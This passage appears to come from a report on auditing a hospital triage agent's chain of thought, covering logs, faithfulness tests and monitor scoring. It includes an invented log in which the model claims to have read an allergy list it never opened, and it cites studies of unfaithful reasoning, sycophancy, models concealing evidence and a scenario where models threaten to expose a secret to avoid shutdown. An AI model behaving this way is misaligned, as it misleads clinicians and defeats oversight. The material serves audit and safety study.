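Ojewale and colleagues don't define an event type for a chain of thought, but signed pointers would work well for one. The model developer could send the hospital a hash of the raw text after each ranking and keep the text itself. An auditor who later obtained the text could compare its hash with the hospital's copy to check whether anyone had edited the text since that night. Until then, the developer would disclose almost nothing.

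So far the design is a small open-source program with worked scenarios, including one about an assistant that drafts clinical notes. Ojewale and colleagues have not tested it in a working hospital. They also point out that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

### A claimed check and a logged one

A hash chain protects an entry from later changes but does not make it true. This limit matters most for the model's own statements. Here is an invented record from the same night for another patient, who has an itchy rash.

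| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | Product software | Run begins; input contains patient number and arrival time only |
| 02:14:09 | Product software | Agent requests "presenting complaint"; result: "itchy rash since dinner" |
| 02:14:11 | Product software | Agent requests "vital signs"; result: pulse 88, blood pressure 124/78, temperature 36.9°C |
| 02:14:15 | Model | "I have read the allergy list and found nothing relevant. Vital signs are normal. Non-urgent." |
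| 02:14:16 | Product software | Agent requests queue change to "non-urgent"; result: awaiting confirmation |
| 02:15:02 | Nurse | Ranking confirmed |

The agent wrote that it had read the allergy list, but the log contains no request for it. The patient may have a serious food allergy, and the nurse who saw the agent's explanation would have thought somebody had already checked.

To find out what an agent did, an auditor needs the log from the software that carries out the agent's requests. The model's own account is not enough. Sentences about checking allergies, for example, are common in medical writing, and a model can write one without having opened the patient's allergy list.

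The auditor should still rule out innocent explanations. The allergy list might have been on the same page as the complaint, and the full tool results would settle that. The logging software might also have failed for a moment. If the hospital's patient-record system keeps its own log of who opened which page, the auditor could check that as well, since logs from two separate systems are much better evidence than one.

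Software could compare claimed checks with logged requests across all 20,000 rankings, which makes this one of the less laborious ways to test a chain of thought. It works only if the agent cannot alter the log. METR's *Updates* for October 2026 warns that AI systems may cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and METR advises treating the tools that record their activity as critical to security.

Even a matching log entry would prove only that the agent had opened the allergy list, not that the list had affected the ranking.

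### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties will apply to the triage agent from December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the developer and the deployer once the system is in use.

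Article 19, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the system's developer to keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the matching duty for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

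None of these provisions mentions chains of thought. Guidance from the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. Article 12 is more precise about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but it doesn't list reasoning among the required records. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*, logs for those systems must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

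A regulator could argue that a chain of thought belongs in the log whenever it would help to identify a risk. The product company could reply that the "events" are the tool calls, the ranking and the nurse's confirmation, and that these are enough to monitor the agent. The company's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "events", but this will be uncertain until regulators or courts decide.

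Even if the regulator won that argument, the duty to keep logs might not cover the raw text. The hospital and the product company never receive the text, so they can't keep it. The model developer has it but did not build the high-risk system, so Article 19 does not obviously apply to the developer. The hospital would do better to require retention in its contract.

Six months may also be too short. If a patient complains after eight months, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the log, and a court cannot order anyone to disclose a record that no longer exists.

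### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

A full trace of a triage decision contains health data about a named patient. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum and recording data about a request rather than its text. The main trail can hold hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records kept under stricter access controls, with every access logged. But the auditor needs the details that a cautious hospital would remove first. If the words "attends often" were redacted, the trace would be useless for investigating the injury.

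Separating the text from the trail also helps with deletion. If the chain contains only a hash of the patient's trace, the hospital can delete the trace when its retention period ends, and auditors can still verify the rest of the chain. The German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen describes the Act's six months as a legal baseline for setting such periods. Staff also have privacy interests, since the trail records how many seconds the nurse spent on each patient. Ojewale and colleagues say that logs should not become an excuse to surveil workers.

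Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the hospital. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens is roughly 40 kilobytes, so a year's 20,000 rankings would take up about 800 megabytes. Tool results might multiply that several times. A model developer that handled a billion such requests a day would accumulate about 40 terabytes daily and would have to be more selective about what it stores.

Reading the records is a bigger burden than storing them. A person reading at an ordinary speed needs about half an hour for a 10,000-token trace, so the 100 traces in the hospital's criterion on records would take about 50 hours. Auditors will need software to pick out the traces worth reading, and they will also have to check its selections.

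Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because an auditor who has seen everything may be unable to publish the evidence for a conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR met this problem in the autumn of 2026, when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Although METR was not studying a model's reasoning, a hospital's auditor could face the same conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and the team conducted about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes training metrics, computing power by type of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts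 for a future one.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could say when Anthropic did so and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe.

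METR published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can examine part of the evidence, a calculation from benchmark scores that gives 1.9. Other reasonable versions of that calculation give figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR's confidence in a figure near two therefore rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't see.

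The access revealed that Anthropic's public wording left out much of the company's own doubt, just as a summary can leave out uncertainty in a model's reasoning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the early warning threshold might already have been crossed by then.

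Readers also have to trust that METR saw a fair selection of material. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities midway through the review. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

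Anthropic has a reasonable case for some secrecy. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and that it gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

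In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The objection is strong when an auditor wants to set a precedent, because other auditors can't apply or criticise a method they haven't seen. It is weaker for a one-off warning, because a regulator with legal powers could then demand the evidence.

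Some findings don't require secret evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests important alongside access. The hospital's auditor could publish invented patient files with and without the note, and anyone with access to the same version of the product could repeat the comparison. For findings that depend on the raw chain of thought, the hospital could copy METR's right to say when a redaction affects a conclusion. It should include that right in the purchase contract for the agent, because its suppliers will have little reason to agree to it after an injury.

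## How to test whether the written reasoning produced the answer

An auditor has to change something and run the triage agent again to find out whether anything it wrote affected the injured patient's ranking. In a hint test, the auditor adds a clue or an irrelevant fact to the input, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the chain of thought mentions the addition. In a step-replacement test, the auditor keeps the input the same, changes one step of the chain of thought, lets the model continue from there, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

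Hint tests can expose a cause that the written reasoning omits, while step-replacement tests measure how much the answer depends on the steps it includes. The hospital's agent could do well on step replacement and badly on a hint test, because its stated reasons may be real but incomplete.

### Hint tests

A typical hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a line stating that a professor thinks the answer is A.
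3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

If the model switches to the hinted answer on 50 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of them, its acknowledgement rate is 20 per cent. However, a model can also switch by chance. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this risk by using hints that always point to a wrong answer and only questions that the model gets right without the hint, so a switch is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. The questions are also open-ended, which makes a chance match less likely than on a question with four options, where random guessing would pick the hinted answer a quarter of the time.

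In an early test of this kind in 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice material so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and that their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks.

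In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in a question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so an auditor shouldn't take length as a sign of transparency. METR later repeated the Claude 3.7 Sonnet test and got the same result within the margin of error.

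*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. In 41,832 runs, the hints changed the answer 10,276 times. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that gave a user's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time, but acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5 per cent of the time.

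A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. The search is crude, since it also counts sentences that dismiss the hint, but the gap is large. The hospital's auditor should therefore test the raw chain of thought separately from the line or two that the nurse sees.

These percentages also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An auditor can compare two models that the same judge scored in the same way, but not two figures from different studies.

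The choice of hint can also make a model's written reasoning look more reliable than it is. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. The hospital should test the actual note, because the words "attends often" look like ordinary background information, and a model's reasoning may omit them even if it readily mentions a scandalous hint.

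### How many rankings the note caused

Suppose the auditor picks 200 past files of borderline patients, whose ranking could easily change, and has the agent rank each patient with and without the note. Everything else in the files stays the same.

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked non-urgent | 60 | 120 |
| Ranked higher | 140 | 80 |

Only 60 patients were non-urgent without the note, so at most 60 of the 120 would have been non-urgent anyway. The note must account for the rest:

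- rankings due to the note ≥ 120 − 60 = 60

Now suppose that 24 of the 120 chains of thought mention the note. Even if all 24 belong to patients whose ranking the note changed, the others changed silently:

- rankings changed without a mention ≥ 60 − 24 = 36

The agent's acknowledgement rate is therefore at most 24 out of 60, or 40 per cent. Dividing 24 by 120 would give 20 per cent, which could be too low, because up to half of the 120 chains of thought had no influence to acknowledge.

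Both results are minimums, and an auditor who keeps the results for each patient can get more precise figures. Suppose 55 patients were ranked non-urgent in both versions, 65 only with the note, and 5 only without it. The note then moved 65 patients down the queue, 5 more than the minimum of 60. If 10 of the 24 mentions belong to the 55 patients whose ranking stayed the same, only 14 of the 65 chains of thought mention the note, and the other 51 patients moved down with no mention of it.

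The auditor chose borderline patients, so these numbers do not show how often the note changes a ranking in an ordinary year. To estimate that, the auditor would need a random sample of the files that contain the note.

### Step-replacement tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that most later work has adapted. In one example, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2 per cent of the population have at least four. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in the model's written working and let it continue. It arrived at 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent, so changing the written step changed the answer.

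Lanham and colleagues also cut chains of thought short and asked the model for an answer. This changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, which suggests that the model's answer to those questions was often fixed before it wrote its reasons. They did not regard any one of their tests as conclusive, since each can rule out one way for a chain of thought to be unfaithful.

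Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, writes the procedure as a formula. In plain notation:

- original answer: a = f(q, s1, …, sk, …, sn)
- answer after the change: a\* = f(q, s1, …, sk′, …, sn\*)
- sensitivity = 1 − S(a, a\*)

Here f is the model, q is the question, and s1 to sn are the steps it wrote. The auditor replaces step k with a contradictory version, sk′, and the model regenerates all the later steps. S measures how similar the original and new answers are, from 0 to 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the answer stayed the same despite the contradiction. For the triage agent, S could be 1 if the ranking is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

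Khanzadeh applied this test to an agent based on GPT-4o, reversed the logic of its first step and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare the answers. Average sensitivity was 0.062 for general knowledge, 0.030 for science and 0.329 for mathematics. In one case, Khanzadeh made the agent start from a denial that humans cause climate change, and it still reached almost the same conclusion as before.

The numbers deserve little weight. The paper describes 500 queries in its setup but 30 traces in its discussion, and its rates of unchanged answers, 92 per cent in general knowledge and 96 per cent in science, could not both come from 30 traces. The interpretation is also doubtful. Khanzadeh treats an unchanged answer as a sign that the written reasoning did not produce it, but also notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer. If the agent wrote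 down that correction, its chain of thought may have described fairly accurately how it reached the answer.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) alter a step in a model's written reasoning and distinguish cases where the model ignores the alteration, corrects it openly, or carries the error through to a wrong answer. Most of their evidence comes from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google.

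| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Carried it through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the model found the questions, the more its answers depended on what it had written. The kind of error in the reasoning mattered much less. Jia and Mu found the same pattern in a Llama model, but in a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, far fewer errors reached the answer. The AI judge's verdicts on whether a model ignored or corrected an error are unreliable, because they changed drastically with the wording of the judge's instructions. The share of errors that reached the answer did not depend on that wording.

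The broadest test of larger commercial models is in Saffarini's *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, which covers eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. For each of 30 problems, Saffarini altered each model's own chain of thought in four ways: changing the arithmetic, reversing the logic, swapping a fact or deleting a step. In each of the 1,320 trials, the model had to give the answer that followed from the altered reasoning and, separately, an answer worked out from scratch.

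Across all models, 56.1 per cent of trials counted as faithful. The newest large models scored 67 to 69 per cent, older ones 50 to 59 per cent, and the smallest 35 to 42 per cent. With 120 trials per model, each score could be off by about nine points either way, so the broad trend is more reliable than the ranking of individual models. Saffarini's companion paper, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, counts a trial as a failure only if the model keeps its answer even though it can repeat the altered reasoning on demand, which happened in roughly a fifth of trials.

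When asked whether an altered chain of thought contained an error, the models found it 4.1 per cent of the time with a hint and 1.5 per cent without one. This is a good reason not to let the triage agent check its own reasoning. Saffarini also warns that labelling the steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on raised apparent detection above 95 per cent, because it turned the task into comparing strings of text.

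### Testing each step against its premises

Auditors can combine the two approaches by changing the input and seeing which written steps change. In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) did this with 50 logic puzzles built from made-up words, such as "every wumpus is a tumpus". Each puzzle has a known correct proof, so Nakamura could check the results.

The audit replaces a word in a premise with a newly invented one and reruns the model. If a step's conclusion changes, that step depends on the premise. Nakamura also rewords the premise without changing its meaning, for example from "all" to "every". A step that changes after this rewording depends on the phrasing, so the audit does not count it as logically dependent on the premise.

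On GPT-4o, the audit found 82.0 per cent of the dependences that existed, and 79.4 per cent of those it reported were real. This gives an F1 score of 0.806, where 1 would be perfect. A common alternative, which runs the model several times and checks whether its answers agree, scored 0.343. Agreement between runs shows that a model is consistent, but not which premises it used.

Nakamura found 30 steps that cited a premise but did not change when the premise did. Some of these may be false alarms, because the audit is known to miss some dependencies. Suppose the premises are "Alex is a wumpus" and "every wumpus is a tumpus". If the auditor replaces "wumpus" with the same new word in both, the model still concludes that Alex is a tumpus, so the step looks independent of a premise that it needs.

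The method suits puzzles in which a program can read every conclusion. A triage agent's prose would be harder to score, but the auditor could try a similar test by changing the patient's recorded temperature from 36.9°C to 39.5°C. If the agent still wrote "temperature normal", it could not have been relying on the recorded value.

### Chance and misleading edits

A model can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Even after Nakamura set this randomness to the minimum, unexplained variation between runs caused 36 of the audit's 39 false alarms. Suppose the hospital's auditor ran the 200 files twice without the note. The agent might rank 60 patients as non-urgent each time, but replace ten of the first 60 with ten others in the second run. If the auditor compared the two runs patient by patient, ten patients would appear to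 have moved down the queue, though their files had not changed.

Some of the 65 patients in the earlier count could be of this kind. The totals are more reliable, though not exact. With one run of each file, chance could plausibly move the difference of 60 by up to about 19 in either direction. Repeated runs, which the hospital's criterion on hidden influence already requires, give a much clearer result. If the injured patient's file were rated non-urgent in nine out of ten runs with the note and one out of ten without it, that would be far stronger evidence than a single pair of runs.

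Step-replacement tests have a further problem, because the auditor inserts text that the model might never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of inserting a thought, such as a doubt about the current plan. One was to write the sentence by hand, and the other was to rerun the model from that point until it produced a sentence with the required meaning. In one scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding plan in 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.4 per cent for the model's own sentences. The handwritten sentences also changed the final decision much less. An auditor who used only handwritten edits could easily conclude that the reasoning did not matter, when the model had just disregarded an odd sentence.

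Editing a model's written reasoning can also overstate how much the model relies on it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished chains of thought that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the text cut one small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed only the line that stated the answer, the same corruption cut accuracy by 4 points. The original test had mostly detected where the answer was written, not where the model worked it out. The effect was strong in small models and almost absent in the largest one tested.

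Garcia recommends that testers check whether the model can answer without a chain of thought, note where the answer appears in the reasoning, and corrupt each part of the reasoning in turn. The triage agent ends its reasoning with the word "non-urgent". If the auditor changed that word and the ranking changed too, the test would prove only that the agent can copy its answer from the last line.

Editing a model's written reasoning, even carefully, may overstate how much the model relies on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, puzzles that required looking up one fact after another. When they replaced a stated step in the text, the model switched to the answer implied by the new step 88.2 per cent of the time. When they instead made the equivalent change to the model's internal activations, it switched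 76.9 per cent of the time. The gap was widest on the easiest puzzles, at about 20 percentage points. One possible reason is that the model rereads the altered text and follows it, even though it had not relied on that step in the original run. They advise treating scores from text edits as upper limits.

### Which answers to score

Researchers often test only the questions a model answered correctly, as Jia and Mu did. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how this affects the result. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the new answer was the one the change required.

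GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed this check on 50.7 per cent of 1,000 problems. It had answered 515 of the original problems correctly, and among those it passed on about 299, or 58.1 per cent. Scoring only the correct answers therefore raised its measured faithfulness by 7.4 percentage points. In general:

- gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

A is 1 if the model passes the check and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when passing and being correct tend to go together. The gap is zero if passing is unrelated to being correct, or if the model is always correct. Three other models also had positive gaps, of 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, but the two smallest could be due to chance.

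The gap arises partly because easier problems are more likely to survive the selection. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 42.8 per cent of the gap, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. They recommend scoring every trace where possible and otherwise stating which traces the score covers.

The hospital has a stronger reason to follow this advice, because testing only rankings that doctors agreed with would exclude the patients whom the note had harmed. Other measures of faithfulness also seem to be weakest when the model's answer is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested several on 1,303 traces that people had already labelled, and found that detection failed in those cases.

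*CRoS* uses only questions that the model initially gets right, to make it easier to attribute a changed answer to the hint, so its score covers only those questions. The hospital doesn't need that restriction, because it can compare the same file with and without the note even if the original ranking was wrong.

### Why mentioning a factor is not enough

The hospital calculation gave the agent credit for all 24 mentions of the note, but some might not deserve it. The agent could write "attends often, but this should not affect urgency" and then rank the patient lower because of the note. It could also mention the note in passing but rank the patient based on pulse. A mention shows that the model processed the information, but the auditor still has to compare the rankings to see how the information affected them.

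A model can also state a reason that had little effect on its decision. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models threaten to reveal a person's secret to avoid being shut down. Some of the models wrote that their own survival came first. When the researchers reran the reasoning until such statements no longer appeared, the decision hardly changed. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect on it.

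The same study shows how a hidden factor can influence an answer by shaping the reasoning that produces it. The researchers took 40 questions on which a hint had swayed a model without appearing in its chain of thought. They copied the opening sentences of each chain of thought into a new run without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to double-check. The word "wait", which often signals double-checking, appeared 30 per cent less often in the hinted runs.

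In another experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B to decide whether to interview a job applicant, and changed only the name on the CV. The name affected which remarks the model tended to make, for example about whether the applicant was overqualified, and these remarks affected the decision.

The note at the hospital could work the same way, leading the agent to emphasize a normal temperature and give little attention to the patient's pain. A step-replacement test would correctly show that the written reasons determined the ranking, but only a comparison with and without the note would show why the agent chose those reasons.

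### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought explains an answer only if someone has verified the connection. In one of their examples, a model was given a trigonometry problem with the added hint that the answer is 4. It wrote several steps ending at 4, including some invented arithmetic, and an analysis of its internals found that those steps had little effect on the answer. In another example, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure of 13 in the next step without comment and gets the right perimeter, although following the written steps would give a different one.

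Of the 42 medical AI papers sampled, 16 presented the chain of thought as a way to make the model interpretable.

METR replies that the usual hint tests are too easy because a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect its written reasoning to mention the hint. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required a calculation or a puzzle. It paired them with mathematics problems that each model had failed all ten times it tried, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. It also measured how well each model could solve the clues without writing any reasoning.

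When the models needed to write out their reasoning to use a clue, they nearly always showed the main steps or mentioned the clue. METR found only three possible exceptions in 21,272 runs. Under a stricter test, which required the model to say that it had used the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, which might have made them more open about using them, although the results held up under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

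Other evidence supports the reply. Jia and Mu found that answers depended more on the text as questions got harder, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which reviews the debate, accepts that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. But this pattern holds only up to a point. Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller model in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's study, relied less on its stated steps as the puzzles got longer. Their internal measure fell from 68 per cent with two lookups to 30 per cent with six. METR used only clues that a model could solve at least 95 per cent of the time with written reasoning, so its result applies to tasks that a model can do, but only by writing.

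Mayne, Kang and colleagues instead tested whether a model's accounts of its own decisions help an observer predict what it will do with similar inputs. The accounts consistently helped, though imperfectly. A doctor who had read the agent's reasons for one patient might well predict its ranking of the next more accurately, at least if neither file contained the note.

METR's finding gives little reason to trust a two-word note. It would be more relevant to a patient with several illnesses and a dozen medicines, if the agent could rank that patient correctly only by working through the interactions in writing.

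## How to measure whether a reader would catch a problem

The triage agent could leave things out of its chain of thought and still be reasonably safe to use, as long as whoever reads its traces notices when a ranking is wrong. The hospital can test this by giving a monitor a set of traces, some with a known problem and some without, and counting how often the monitor is right.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* why OpenAI tests whether a reader would catch a problem rather than whether the reasoning is fully faithful, which they consider too strict and hard or even impossible to measure. They give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is not completely faithful because it leaves out part of the calculation, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. Similarly,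 an agent that writes "39.5°C, so urgent" without adding that this is a fever has omitted something every nurse knows.

A monitor can miss a problem because the text lacks the relevant information or presents it in a form the monitor can't follow. A more capable monitor may help in the second case. The hospital's note lacks the information, so the monitor would need something besides the chain of thought, such as the patient's file.

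### Three kinds of test

In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, which it divides into three kinds.

In an intervention evaluation, as in a hint test, the tester first changes the model's input, for example by adding "attends often" to a patient's file. The tester then asks the monitor whether the chain of thought shows that the change influenced the model, so the result depends on the monitor as well as the text.

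Process evaluations use tasks that have only a few valid routes to the right answer. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took. For example, a patient with a serious infection might have a normal pulse only because of a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. If doctors agree that nobody could rank this patient correctly without noticing the drug, the monitor should find that step in the model's reasoning whenever the ranking is correct.

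An outcome-property evaluation concerns a property the tester can measure without the chain of thought, such as whether a coding model cheated on its task. The hospital's log records whether the agent opened a patient's vital signs before ranking that patient. A tester could give the monitor only the chain of thought and ask it to identify the rankings the agent made without opening the vital signs.

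Most of the problems in OpenAI's set are misconduct or bias, but it also includes ordinary tasks in which the model does nothing wrong. The hospital is more worried about honest errors, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes among the things monitoring should detect. A good average across many tests would not reassure the hospital much either, because the score on one test can still be very low. OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general, but scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear.

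### Why the score multiplies two rates

The score combines two measurements:

- true positive rate (TPR) = problem traces that the monitor flags ÷ all problem traces
- true negative rate (TNR) = sound traces that the monitor leaves alone ÷ all sound traces
- score = TPR × TNR

OpenAI calls the score g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR). A monitor that flags every trace has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0.

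Suppose a monitor ignores the traces and flags a share p of them at random. It flags the same share of problem traces and sound ones:

- score from guessing = p × (1 − p)

A monitor that guesses can score at most 0.25, by tossing a coin (p = one half). A score below 0.25 doesn't prove that a monitor is guessing, because one that catches a fifth of the problems and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.20.

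Accuracy and F1, two better-known measures, work badly when problems are rare. Accuracy is the share of all traces that the monitor classifies correctly. F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose the hospital's monitor reads the whole trace, including the patient's file, and flags rankings that look too low for the recorded symptoms. It has a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95. The table compares it with three useless monitors on two sets of rankings: the year's 20,000, of which the note affects 200, and a test set in which the note affects half.

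| Monitor | Accuracy over the year | F1 over the year | F1 on the test set | TPR × TNR on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 1% | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hospital's monitor | 95% | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The monitor that never flags anything has the highest accuracy over the year. It does not have the highest F1, but a monitor that flags everything in the test set still gets an F1 of 0.67, and the F1 of the hospital's own monitor drops from 0.86 to 0.24 only because the problem is rarer in real life. The product of the two rates is 0.76 in both settings, so testers can use it to compare results from test sets with different proportions of problems.

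### From a score to a day's alarms

Because the score ignores how rare a problem is, the hospital has to work out for itself how many alarms to expect:

- true alarms = 200 × 0.80 = 160
- false alarms = 19,800 × 0.05 = 990
- share of alarms that are right = 160 ÷ 1,150 ≈ 14%

The monitor raises about three alarms a day, but only about three a week are correct. It misses the other 40 affected patients. Whoever handles the alarms will find nothing wrong six times out of seven, even though the monitor's score of 0.76 sounds respectable. So many false alarms are a problem for the design of human oversight.

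Two monitors with the same score can create very different amounts of work. If the rates were the other way round, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80, the score would still be 0.76. The monitor would catch 190 of the 200 affected patients but raise 3,960 false alarms, and fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms would be right. The hospital would check 11 alarms a day instead of three to find 30 more patients a year. That might be reasonable if the injuries were serious enough.

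If the supplier instead raised the TNR from 0.95 to 0.99 and left the TPR at 0.80, the score would rise only from 0.76 to 0.79. But false alarms would fall from 990 to 198, and 45 per cent of alarms would be correct. A hospital buying a monitor should therefore ask for both rates and for the number of problem traces used to calculate the TPR.

All these figures assume that the monitor can see the patient's file. A monitor that read only the chain of thought could barely distinguish the affected rankings from the rest, because the agent never mentions the note. If it flagged 5 per cent of both groups, it would catch 10 affected patients and raise the same 990 false alarms. Its score would be about 0.05, and the hospital would do as well by picking files at random. The same monitor might be excellent at spotting an ignored blood-pressure reading, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing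 which problem it was measured on.

### What OpenAI found in the models of 2025

OpenAI ran its evaluations on its own reasoning models of the time, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, and on three models from other developers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. More capable monitors generally did better, as did monitors that put more effort into each trace. Results also improved faster with added effort when the monitor could read the chain of thought.

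OpenAI found that models tended to be easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, while Anthropic found that chains of thought omitting a hint were longer than those acknowledging it. Both findings can hold because OpenAI compared models at different levels of reasoning effort and Anthropic compared individual chains of thought. A hospital might well get more informative traces by raising the agent's reasoning effort, but it could not assume that the longest traces were the most complete.

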